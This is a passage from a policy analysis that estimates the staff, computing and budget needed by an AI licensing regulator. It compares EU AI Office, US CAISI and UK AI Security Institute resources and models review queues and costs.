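It's also unclear whether 200 people was the right number to enforce the platform rules. Christoph notes that none of the early proceedings against platforms led to a fine in the first year, although he thinks they persuaded companies to take the law seriously. That is some evidence that the Commission could use its powers with a modest team, but it is little help in estimating how many people a thorough job would take.

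In May 2026, Christoph cited a recent report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models. Pour Demain also found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, or whether it based the number on a count of tasks.

Those 160 people would work on more than frontier safety, because many general-purpose models are far from the frontier. If they covered only the 30 or so companies that received the office's first requests for information, the office would have about five staff per company, though it would presumably assign many more of them to the leading developers.

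The office's duties could also grow. When Christoph wrote, EU lawmakers were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. A staff total that didn't allow for this extra work would be too low if the change took effect.

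### Who said "more than 150"?

The third European figure appeared in August 2026 in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, which reported that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. The sentence containing that figure gives no source, though the one before it credits AI researcher Théophile Touzet with an estimate that around 35 people currently do this work.

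Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, attributes the same figure of 35 to Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI. Soares quotes her directly and names her employer, so the Swedish site probably got her first name wrong. The figure of "more than 150" may also be hers, but Soares doesn't report her giving it, so it is safer to treat it as an unattributed press figure than as SaferAI's estimate.

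In her interview with Soares, Touzet argued that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies developing the most capable models. An enforcement body can handle a staff shortage this way because it can leave some developers alone for a while, but a licensing regulator would block a release with every application it set aside. A staff large enough for the AI Office could therefore be too small for a licensing regulator covering the same companies.

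### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission has presented its own plans as additions to existing staff. In December 2023 it promised 80 extra people for the AI Act, which Voss called insufficient. He also complained that the new posts seemed to be spread across the whole office, including its work on international coordination and AI for social good. By September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 that year.

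That plan would have brought the whole office to about 160 people. Pour Demain recommended the same number for supervising general-purpose models alone, so an office with 160 staff in total would still be well short of its recommendation.

Two later requests are for particular duties. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox (a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision). In July 2026, Soares reported that the Commission had proposed 38 more staff for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, which would raise the office's staff from 145 to 183. The 38 may be part of the 53 or in addition to them.

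These requests are closer to workload estimates than Voss's figure is, because they link a number of posts to a list of duties. But an official asking for posts also has to consider what the budget negotiators will accept, so outsiders cannot tell from the figures of 53 and 38 how many people the Commission would want if money were no constraint.

### Do the European figures confirm each other?

At most one of the three figures, 150, 160 and 200, could be an independent estimate based on data. Voss borrowed his number from other bodies, and Dagens PS gave no basis for its own. The similarity of the figures is therefore not strong evidence that they are right.

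The figures may also have influenced one another. In 2025, Transformer used the figure of 200 from Voss's opinion article as a benchmark for the office's hiring plans. Pour Demain and whoever supplied the figure of 150 could easily have known about Voss's figure too. "More than 150" could also be a loose version of Pour Demain's "at least 160", which had been public for months, or of the UK staff number that Voss cited. There is no direct evidence of copying, but there is too little evidence of independence to treat the agreement as meaningful.

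The three totals also refer to different jobs and dates, so the Voss and Pour Demain proposals are less similar than their staff numbers. Voss wanted 200 people by the end of 2025 for two units with duties across the Act. Pour Demain wanted 160 by 2030 for general-purpose models. If the work grows as fast as the projected number of models, 160 people in 2030 would each have much more to do than 160 people in 2025.

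All three figures are minimums, worded as "over" or "at least", and nobody proposed an upper limit. Voss and Pour Demain were both arguing that the office was too small, which required only a minimum. A legislature designing a new regulator would also want to know when more staff would stop being useful, but that can't be determined from these figures.

### $100 million for the American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to license them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the bills discussed here use the earlier name.

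Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House science committee hearing in July 2026 that he believed CAISI needed "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This is ten times what Congress gave the centre for fiscal 2026. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the centre could use more resources but didn't name an amount.

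Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to vote the money separately. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

Accounts differ on why the bill has the lower figure. According to FedScoop, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, to reflect the extra work lawmakers expected of CAISI. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

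Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that a House rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule prevents bills from giving an agency more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for CAISI. Both explanations could be partly true, since a member can present an amendment for discussion and withdraw it before a vote. If the ceiling did determine the $20 million, that figure doesn't indicate how much the work would cost.

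The $100 million had already appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the draft, CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Because CAISI would license auditors rather than models, the number of models would mainly affect the auditors' workload.

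H.R. 9363 leaves out that licensing role, yet Obernolte proposed the same $100 million. If he had added up the cost of each duty, removing a major one should have changed the total. This suggests that the figure is a judgement about the right scale for the centre. His remark about not knowing exactly what the centre would need also supports this reading.

The UK institute may have been the model for that scale, although neither FedScoop nor Transformer says so. Associated Press describes CAISI's $10 million as about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, and the UK institute's at almost six times that, or just under $90 million. The UK institute has around 250 staff, so it would spend $320,000 to $360,000 per person,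 close to the NRC's $342,000. At those costs, $100 million would pay for 280 to 310 people, and $20 million for about 60.

The real number of staff could be lower. Kratsios told the committee that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. If the centre had to match some of that pay, it could hire fewer of them with the same money. Testing also needs a lot of computing power, which leaves less money for salaries.

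Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same as it does now, slightly better and slightly more of it. This is one expert's view, but it is consistent with the estimate that $20 million would fund sixty staff. That would be a reasonable size for a small testing institute. Supervising five large developers as closely as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks would take 75 to 100 people, so a staff of sixty would struggle to do it.

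For a licensing regulator with the middle workload of about 50 releases a year, $100 million would be $2 million per release. That is about four times the cost of judging one safety case at the NRC's hourly rate, so there would be money left for testing, supervision and legal work. But the budget would not cover reviews as long as those for a nuclear construction permit, since 17 of them, at about $9 million each, would cost $153 million.

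### An office for 100 to 1,000 reports

A much smaller proposal, from 2024, would set up an office to receive reports of dual-use AI capabilities (those useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). The office would have 15 full-time-equivalent staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Because the proposal includes a caseload, readers can work out how much staff time each report would get.

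Fifteen people working 1,500 hours a year each provide 22,500 hours, which is 225 hours per report if there are 100 reports and about 22 if there are 1,000. The true figures would be lower, because someone also has to manage the office and write its procedures. Twenty-two hours is enough to read a report, ask the developer a few questions and pass the report to the right agency. Judging a safety case takes about 1,500 hours, so the same 15 people could judge about 15 a year if they did nothing else.

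The proposal keeps the same number of staff across a tenfold range in the number of reports. That can work for an office that sorts reports, because in a busy year the staff can skim most of them and spend their time on the most worrying ones, but a licensing regulator couldn't skim most of its applications.

The budget is about $533,000 per employee, more than 1.5 times the NRC's figure. A small office can't spread the cost of secure computers and management over many people, which may explain part of the difference. At that rate, $100 million would pay for only about 190 staff at a licensing regulator.

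### The proposals side by side

The fourth column converts between staff and money at the NRC's $342,000 per employee. The conversion is only a rough guide for the EU, where pay scales differ.

| Proposal | Duties | Total | Rough equivalent | Basis | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, 2024 | Implementing the AI Act in two units, by the end of 2025 | Over 200 staff | $68 million a year | Comparison with the platform team and the UK institute | A minimum |
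| Pour Demain, as reported by Christoph, 2026 | Supervising general-purpose models, by 2030 | At least 160 staff | $55 million a year | Christoph gives no method | A minimum |
| Dagens PS, 2026, without a named source | Supervising the most powerful models | Over 150 staff | $51 million a year | None given | "Probably", and a minimum |
| European Commission, 2026 | All the AI Office's work | 183 staff, including 38 new posts | $63 million a year | Posts for new enforcement tasks | Depends on the 2027 budget |
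| Obernolte, 2026 | Testing models and setting standards | About $100 million a year | 290 staff | His judgement | He says the exact need is unknown |
| H.R. 9363, 2026 | The same | $20 million a year | 58 staff | Matches a House spending ceiling | None |
| Dual-use reporting office, 2024 | Receiving reports of capabilities | 15 FTE and $8 million a year | — | Comes with an expected caseload | 100 to 1,000 reports |

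Only the reporting office, which has the simplest job, has an expected number of cases. For the larger bodies, the best available workload estimate is the worksheet by Stein and colleagues. The EU totals are at the low end of the "hundreds" of auditors they expected a public body to need, but this match is a weak test of their estimate because "hundreds" could mean almost any number from 200 to 900.

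The EU proposals for 160 and 200 staff would provide about 13 and 17 people, respectively, for each of the twelve developers above the EU's compute threshold, close to the Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 per bank. Supervising these developers at roughly the Federal Reserve's staffing level would therefore leave few or no people for legal work, rule-writing and smaller companies. If the number of developers above the threshold doubled by 2030, Pour Demain's proposed staff of 160 would provide fewer than seven people per developer.

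The same 160 people would have trouble running a licensing system that did much testing. If each person works 10 months a year, judging 50 safety cases at 10 person-months each would take 50 of the 160. If the regulator also repeated a tenth of the tests, full reviews of all 50 releases would take 60 to 375 reviewers, based on the expert range. Short reviews of minor updates would reduce this number. Even so, whether 160 people are enough depends mostly on who runs the tests. The EU can partly avoid this question because its office chooses which models to evaluate.

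The United States may get a better-founded official estimate. According to Transformer, Obernolte's bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and whether it should have more powers and funding. If Congress passes the bill, the people doing the study could decide on the powers first and then count the staff needed to use them.

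## What staff and budget does a full calculation give?

A regulator covering twelve developers and making about 50 decisions a year would need roughly 435 staff and $220 million a year if it repeats a tenth of the developers' tests. With narrower duties, about 95 staff and $39 million a year could be enough. A regulator covering twenty developers and running the most dangerous tests itself could need about 1,660 staff and over $1 billion a year. These totals are illustrative. Several inputs are guesses, and changing one can more than triple the staff.

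### Twenty reviews a year

Suppose the law covers the twelve developers above the EU's compute threshold but exempts minor updates. In a year they release 17 flagships and three updates big enough to need a full review, so the regulator has 20 releases to review. The expert worksheet estimates that judging the evidence takes 4.5 to 24 person-months per release, or 90 to 480 person-months in total. If its staff worked twelve months a year, the regulator would need about 8 to 40 full-time reviewers. If it also collected all the evidence, at 54 to 457 person-months per release, it would need about 90 to 760.

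With ten working months a year instead of twelve, the ranges rise to 9–48 and 109–914. The table also uses ten working months for the low, middle and high workloads.

| Decisions per year | Judges only | Also manages the process and repeats a tenth of the tests | Does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (low) | 5–24 | 12–75 | 54–457 |
| 20 (worked example) | 9–48 | 25–149 | 109–914 |
| 51 (middle) | 23–122 | 63–380 | 277–2,331 |
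| 125 (high) | 56–300 | 155–931 | 678–5,713 |

The top figure of 5,713 staff is more than twice the entire staff of the NRC, and a legislature would be very unlikely to fund that many. The regulator would need them if it repeated every test for every minor update and each test took as long as the most pessimistic experts expected.

The middle values are about 10 person-months for judging, 5 for managing the process and 185 for collecting all the evidence, so a review in which the regulator does everything takes about 200. If the regulator repeats only a tenth of the evidence collection, the review takes 10 + 5 + 18 = 33 person-months. Twenty reviews then need 20 × 33 ÷ 10 = 66 people.

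### Why 66 reviewers would be too few

With exactly 66 reviewers, the regulator could complete 20 reviews in an average year, but the backlog would still grow without limit because applications arrive irregularly and some reviews overrun. During gaps between applications, reviewers lose time that they can't recover in the next busy period.

The simplest model of a queue shows how much spare capacity is needed. Applications arrive at random, one team handles them one at a time, and the length of each review varies randomly around an average. The mean time from application to decision is then:

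**mean time in years = 1 ÷ (reviews the staff could complete per year − applications per year)**

With 20 applications a year and capacity for 24, the mean time is 1 ÷ 4 of a year, or three months. The review takes only about 15 days of that, and the rest is waiting. The mean time falls to 1 ÷ 20 of a year, or about 18 days, with capacity for 40, and rises to a full year with capacity for 21.

| Capacity, in reviews per year | Reviewers | Mean time to a decision | Applications that take over two months |
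|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 69 | 12 months | 85% |
| 24 | 79 | 3 months | 51% |
| 30 | 99 | 5 weeks | 19% |
| 40 | 132 | 18 days | 4% |

Increasing the number of reviewers from 69 to 79 cuts the average time by nine months, while increasing it from 99 to 132 saves less than three weeks. A regulator slightly short of the staff it needs would therefore be very slow, and a small increase in its budget would make it much faster.

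The model is optimistic in one way, because it assigns the whole staff to one application at a time. In practice, a regulator would split them into teams. With four teams and the same total capacity of 24 reviews a year, an application waits about two months and its review takes another two, about four months in all. With capacity for 40, the total is about 40 days, nearly all of it review time.

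Real applications might arrive more or less evenly than random ones. Developers watch each other and often release models close together, which would lengthen the queue. But a flagship model takes months to train, so a regulator that required early notice could plan its year around expected releases.

The queue also depends on the absolute gap between capacity and applications, so small regulators need proportionally more slack. With a 50% margin, a regulator that receives 20 applications has capacity for 30 reviews, and an application takes five weeks on average. A regulator that receives 10 applications has capacity for 15, and the average rises to ten weeks.

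Some of this slack could come from outside the permanent staff. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body could keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly. Reviewers with no application to read could build tests and help write standards. The rest of this calculation uses a 50% margin, which raises the number of reviewers needed for 20 releases from 66 to 99.

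### Supervisors, lawyers and everyone else

Reviewers make up only about a quarter of the staff in this example. The largest other group is supervisors. Their number, 110, is based on the low end of the Federal Reserve's range for its teams at large banks.

The number of lawyers a regulator needs depends on how it works. Stein and colleagues reproduce figures from Van Loo (2019) on the mix of monitoring staff and lawyers at American regulators. Lawyers made up 2% of the combined total at the FDA, 14% at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, 47% at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and nearly all of it at the Federal Trade Commission. An AI regulator that reviews applications and inspects companies would look more like the FDA or the FDIC. It would also have to defend a new law in court, so the calculation uses the FDIC's higher share of 14%,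 or one lawyer for every six reviewers and supervisors.

Writing the rules requires technical people as well as lawyers. Four specialists for each of five subjects (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, security, and the form of safety cases) would total 20.

Supervisors could investigate ordinary incidents, but somebody must be on duty at all hours in case a model escapes its developer's control. One person works about 1,500 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes six people. Two posts take 12, and eight investigators bring the incident team to 20. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the British government is giving £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. If that money lasted four years, it would pay for about 34 people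 at $400,000 each a year.

Finally, the regulator needs managers, recruiters, accountants, and people to run its computers and guard its secrets. The calculation adds one such employee for every three others.

| Function | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 20 releases × 33 person-months, plus 50% spare capacity | 99 |
| Supervision | 15 for each of 5 developers, 5 for each of 7 | 110 |
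| Lawyers | 1 for every 6 reviewers and supervisors | 35 |
| Rule-writing | 4 for each of 5 subjects | 20 |
| Incidents | 2 posts around the clock, plus 8 investigators | 20 |
| Support | 1 for every 3 other staff | 95 |
| **Total** | | **379** |

The regulator could manage with fewer reviewers if supervisors helped with applications, but the figure for support staff may be too low. According to Transformer, about 90 of the 250 staff (36%) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were technical in August 2025. If the 209 reviewers and supervisors in the table made up the same share of the regulator's staff, it would have about 580 people. That probably overstates the need, because AISI's non-technical staff include policy staff as well as support staff.

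### What one employee costs

The 2024 proposal for an office to receive reports of dangerous capabilities budgeted $400,000 a year for each of 15 staff. Technology, outreach and training added another $2 million a year, for a total of about $533,000 per person. The proposal based its costs on the budget of a federal cybersecurity team and relied on special hiring powers and flexible pay to attract AI experts.

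Existing bodies spend a little less, with the NRC and AISI both at around $350,000 per employee.

Pay is only part of the cost of staff. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job advertisement for researchers who try to break the safeguards on AI models, offers £65,000 to £145,000. AISI adds a "technical allowance" to a civil-service base salary, which nearly doubles pay at the top level, from £74,605 to £145,000. It also pays 28.97% of the base, but not the allowance, into the employee's pension. At $1.35 to the pound, salary and pension together cost about $100,000 to $225,000 a year per researcher.

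Salary and pension for a researcher in the middle of the scale come to about $173,000. AISI spends roughly twice that per employee, so a budget that counted only salaries and pensions could be half of what the regulator needs.

| Source | Yearly amount per person | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 reporting-office proposal | $400,000 | Staff costs |
| The same, with technology, outreach and training | $533,000 | Everything |
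| NRC, 2027 request | $342,000 | Everything |
| AISI | $320,000–360,000 | Everything |
| AISI technical staff, 2026 | $100,000–225,000 | Salary and pension |
| EU AI Office job postings, 2025 | $55,000–120,000 | Salary only |

The EU salaries are worth more than they look because, according to Transformer, EU staff pay very little tax. The calculation below uses $350,000 per employee in the low case, $400,000 in the middle case, and $500,000 in the high case. The highest figure would let the regulator pay its specialists well above the usual government scales.

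### The pay gap and who will take the job

Transformer reports that technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million a year, and that a few have pay packages worth hundreds of millions. A million dollars is about five times AISI's top advertised salary and eight times the top of the range at the EU AI Office. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI.

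The regulator could afford to match industry pay for a few key people. Paying 20 senior specialists $1 million each instead of $200,000 would add $16 million a year, or about 7% of the middle budget. Doing the same for all 135 reviewers in the middle case would add $108 million, or about half the budget. The main obstacle to the smaller plan may be that many governments would find it hard to pay a civil servant several times what they pay a minister.

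The AI Office had trouble filling senior posts in 2025. It had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit had attracted researchers from Google, Oxford and AISI. But in September 2025 the unit still had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, nine months after applications for that job had closed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

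Low pay was only one cause. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that a bigger hiring budget would not solve the problem because the pool of European AI talent was so small. By contrast, AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it pays a fraction of what those companies do. It had more freedom over pay than the office and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. That is very few, but together with AISI's growth it suggests that a public body can recruit good people without matching industry pay if it hires quickly and pays well by government standards.

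A licensing regulator would have less freedom in staffing than AISI, because many of its reviewers would need security clearance to handle trade secrets and details of how models could help to make weapons. In Britain, according to AISI, the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence and the highest level at least ten. A foreign specialist could therefore join the regulator but have to wait years to see the most sensitive evidence.

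The United States may respond to the pay gap with short appointments. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress he wanted talented people to come to the federal testing centre for "tours of duty". People might accept lower pay for two years but not for ten. But if a reviewer stays for two years and needs six months to learn the job, the regulator loses a quarter of that person's time, so it would need 180 reviewers instead of 135. Short appointments also mean that many reviewers will soon be looking for work at the companies whose applications they judge.

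AISI took about two years to reach 250 people. At that pace, even a regulator with enough money would take about three and a half years to fill 435 posts.

### The price of running the tests

The computing bill depends on how long the regulator lets a model work on each task. Short standard tests cost little. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a university-led project spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine sets of tasks, or about $4,400 per model. One run isn't very informative, because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Running every task eight times would raise the cost to $320,000, or about $36,000 per model.

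A safety regulator has a particular reason to pay for repeated test runs. If a model produces a working cyberattack in one in eight attempts, a single run would probably miss it, but an attacker who can try eight times has a good chance of getting one.

Harder tests cost more because the model does more work, usually measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that it reads or writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A regulator that stops the model too early will underestimate what it can do. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks that the best models could do went from roughly two hours to 14. On one 20-hour exercise, no model succeeded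 with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The tests are still cheap at the 50-million limit, where AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. A regulator could run 300 such tasks eight times each for about $24,000, or less than $144,000 if every run cost as much as AISI's most expensive one.

Suppose the regulator tests each model on 50 tasks that would each take a person weeks. If it runs each task eight times and each run uses 2 billion tokens, testing one model takes 800 billion tokens. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes an AISI price of roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated computer network. At that rate, the full set of runs would cost about $680,000 per model.

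A newer model could cost far more. Crosley gives list prices for Anthropic's Mythos Preview of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. The set would cost $20 million if every token were charged at the lower price and $100 million at the higher. The real bill would probably be well below this, since AISI's average of $10 per run suggests that agents mostly reread material, which is charged at a large discount. But the price is set by the developer, which in a licensing system is also the applicant.

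A regulator can save money by stopping a test once the result is precise enough. AISI describes this method, which leaves more of the budget for tasks where the outcome is still uncertain. The regulator could also drop tasks that add little information. According to Hugging Face, this cuts computing by a factor of 100 to 200 for ordinary question-and-answer tests without changing the ranking of models much, but only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for tests of AI agents. Hugging Face also points out that developers, auditors and academics keep paying for the same tests because they publish scores without the full records. A regulator with legal powers could demand the records from the developer and spend its own money on new tests.

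The simplest solution is to make the developer supply the computing. Britain offers a partial precedent, as OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for the government's biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Those credits are voluntary, and a regulator that relied on gifts from applicants would be in a weak position. A law could instead require every applicant to give the regulator free use of its model for testing.

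The computing budget for each full review is $100,000 in the low case, enough for spot checks. It is $700,000 in the middle case, enough for the set of 50 long tasks, and $2 million in the high case.

### Secure rooms, outside experts and lawsuits

A regulator that holds unreleased models or weapons-related evidence needs secure offices and computers, and it may need a laboratory. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government will spend £100 million to set up a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which would be about $13.5 million a year if spread over ten years. This is a loose comparison because the lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. A regulator could often do without a lab by testing models at the developer's site or hiring existing laboratories for experiments. The calculation assumes $2 million, $10 million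 and $25 million a year for secure facilities in the three cases.

The budget for outside experts can be estimated from the NRC's larger reviews, where contractors added the equivalent of 18% to staff time. Applying that share to the cost of the reviewers gives about $10 million a year in the middle case. That would pay for about 37 AISI research grants at the maximum of £200,000 per project reported in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

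Litigation is the hardest cost to predict, because it depends on whether a company with billions of dollars at stake decides to sue. The staff total already includes the regulator's own lawyers. The calculation adds $1 million, $5 million or $20 million a year for expert witnesses, document handling and outside counsel.

The evidence for these costs varies widely in quality. The figures for pay and short tests come from published prices. The computing bill for long tests combines a published price with an assumed number of tasks. The contractor share is an actual figure from another industry. The sums for secure offices and litigation are assumptions.

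### Low, middle and high totals

The three cases use the low, middle and high workloads. In the low case, the regulator runs almost no tests and has five supervisors per developer. In the middle case, it repeats a tenth of the tests.

In the high case, the regulator does all the expert red-teaming and testing for hidden capabilities itself, which brings a full review to about 100 person-months. It also assigns 20 supervisors to each of the five leading developers.

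Based on METR's reviews, reviewing a lesser release takes three-tenths as long as reviewing a flagship. In the high case, the calculation uses the same fraction for decisions before training and before internal use. The table uses this fraction to convert all the decisions into an equivalent number of full reviews.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Decisions per year | 10 | 51 | 125 |
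| Equivalent in full reviews | 10 | 27 | 55 |
| Person-months per full review | 15 | 33 | 100 |
| Reviewers, with 50% spare capacity | 23 | 135 | 825 |
| Supervisors | 25 | 110 | 175 |
| Lawyers | 8 | 41 | 167 |
| Rule-writers | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Incident staff | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| Support staff | 24 | 109 | 416 |
| **Total staff** | **96** | **435** | **1,663** |
| Cost per employee | $350,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
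| Staff cost | $34 million | $174 million | $832 million |
| Computing for tests | $1 million | $19 million | $110 million |
| Secure facilities | $2 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| Outside experts | $1 million | $10 million | $74 million |
| Litigation | $1 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| **Total per year** | **$39 million** | **$218 million** | **$1,061 million** |

The example with 20 releases needs 379 staff and about $188 million, close to the middle case. Exempting 31 minor releases reduces the staff by only 56, because a repeat review is short and the supervisors are needed either way.

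Decisions would be slow in the low case, taking a mean of about ten weeks with 23 reviewers. Halving that time would require about eight more reviewers, which would enlarge the review team by about a third but add little to the whole budget.

The regulator could need more staff than in the high case. If it ran every test itself at the high workload, it would need about 2,900 people, slightly more than the whole NRC.

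### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle-case values, which give 435 staff. The assumptions with the most effect are at the top.

| Assumption | Range | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the testing the regulator does | None to all | 320–1,490 |
| Which developers and decisions the law covers | Low workload to high workload | 250–710 |
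| Share of lawyers | The FDA's to the SEC's | 385–670 |
| Supervisors per developer | 5 to 20 | 355–635 |
| Time to review a lesser release | A tenth of a full review to the same | 380–615 |
| Spare capacity for reviews | 20% to 100% | 390–505 |

Testing has by far the largest effect on the estimate. Testing, coverage and supervision are all mostly choices for the legislature. Only the time needed to review a lesser release depends mainly on the technology, and a regulator could measure it within a year or two of opening. A clear decision about the regulator's duties would therefore narrow the estimate more than better research before the law passes.

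The budget also depends on prices. Raising the cost per employee from $350,000 to $500,000 increases the middle budget from about $195 million to $264 million. The price of computing could matter much more. If developers supplied it free, the budget would fall to about $199 million. If the regulator paid Mythos Preview's $25 per million tokens for every long test, the budget would rise to about $743 million, more than the cost of employing the staff to run every test. In practice the regulator would cut back its tests long before it paid that much, so its reviews would probably be weaker if the law left it to buy access at list prices.

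## How far short are today's AI institutes and offices?

The middle-case regulator, with 435 staff and $218 million a year, would have about 1.7 times the staff of the UK AI Security Institute and 2.5 times its budget. It would have at least five times the staff of the American testing centre and nearly 15 times its budget. The two units that enforce the EU's AI Act would need about six times their present staff to match it. Only the EU office has legal powers over developers, but developers there don't need approval to release a model.

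### What each body has in late 2026

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | At most about 80 (estimate for July 2026) | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with a loan (fiscal 2026) | None; it tests models under voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 (August 2025) | About £66 million, or $89 million (September 2026) | None |
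| EU AI Office | 145 (July 2026), with 71 in the two enforcement units (August 2026) | About $50 million (estimate, at the NRC's cost per employee) | Since August 2, 2026, it can demand documents and access to models, impose fines and close the EU market to a model |

Mint calls the British institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. If so, every other national institute has less than £66 million a year and would need more than 2.5 times its current budget to reach the middle case for a licensing regulator.

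### The American centre

The American centre, CAISI, had taken its new name by October 12, 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used it. It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop. The technology-fund loan of $10 million over two years adds $5 million for now.

The $55 million figure that also appears in discussions of the centre's budget is the minimum that Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, to spend on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ quotes the instruction, which allows "up to" $10 million for work through the centre.

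The American centre's staff numbers have to be estimated. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many people. Dividing the British institute's 250 by three gives a maximum of about 80 for the American centre, or somewhat more if the British institute had grown since that count. The centre's $15 million budget would pay for only 44 people at the NRC's cost per employee, though it could have more if NIST pays some of them from the rest of its AI money.

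The centre also lacks a permanent leader. Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, and other staff have left too. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA, citing The Information. That would be a significant loss for an office of 80 or fewer, though the three might continue doing much the same work.

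The budget for 2027 is unsettled. NIST (2026) has asked for $17 million more for AI, partly to expand the centre. Even if the centre got all of it, its budget would be $27 million a year, about 70% of the budget in the low case. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House committee's version would cut it slightly further. Either cut could make it harder for the centre to borrow people or equipment from the rest of the agency.

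Congress had not passed any regular spending bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began on October 1 (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). A temporary law funds the government until December 11 (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). That law keeps military construction largely at its 2026 level. It probably does the same for the centre's funding, which would mean $10 million a year.

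The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls and would get $414.2 million under the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is 41 times the centre's appropriation. Most of the bureau's work has nothing to do with reviewing AI models, so its staff don't belong in the comparison, but the department's power to restrict a model comes from export controls, not from the centre.

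### Is the British budget six or eight times the American one?

Associated Press' "about one-eighth" and Transformer's "almost six times" can both be right, because each country has two plausible budget figures.

The British government's 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from a £2 billion package for AI that Highways Magazine says covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly, £240 million is £60 million a year. Mint's figure of £66 million could include money from elsewhere, or the institute may plan to spend more in some years than in others.

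Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the two British figures are $80 million and $89 million. The American total is $10 million without the loan and $15 million with it.

| British budget | Divided by $10 million | Divided by $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million ($80 million) | 8.0 | 5.4 |
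| £66 million ($89 million) | 8.9 | 5.9 |

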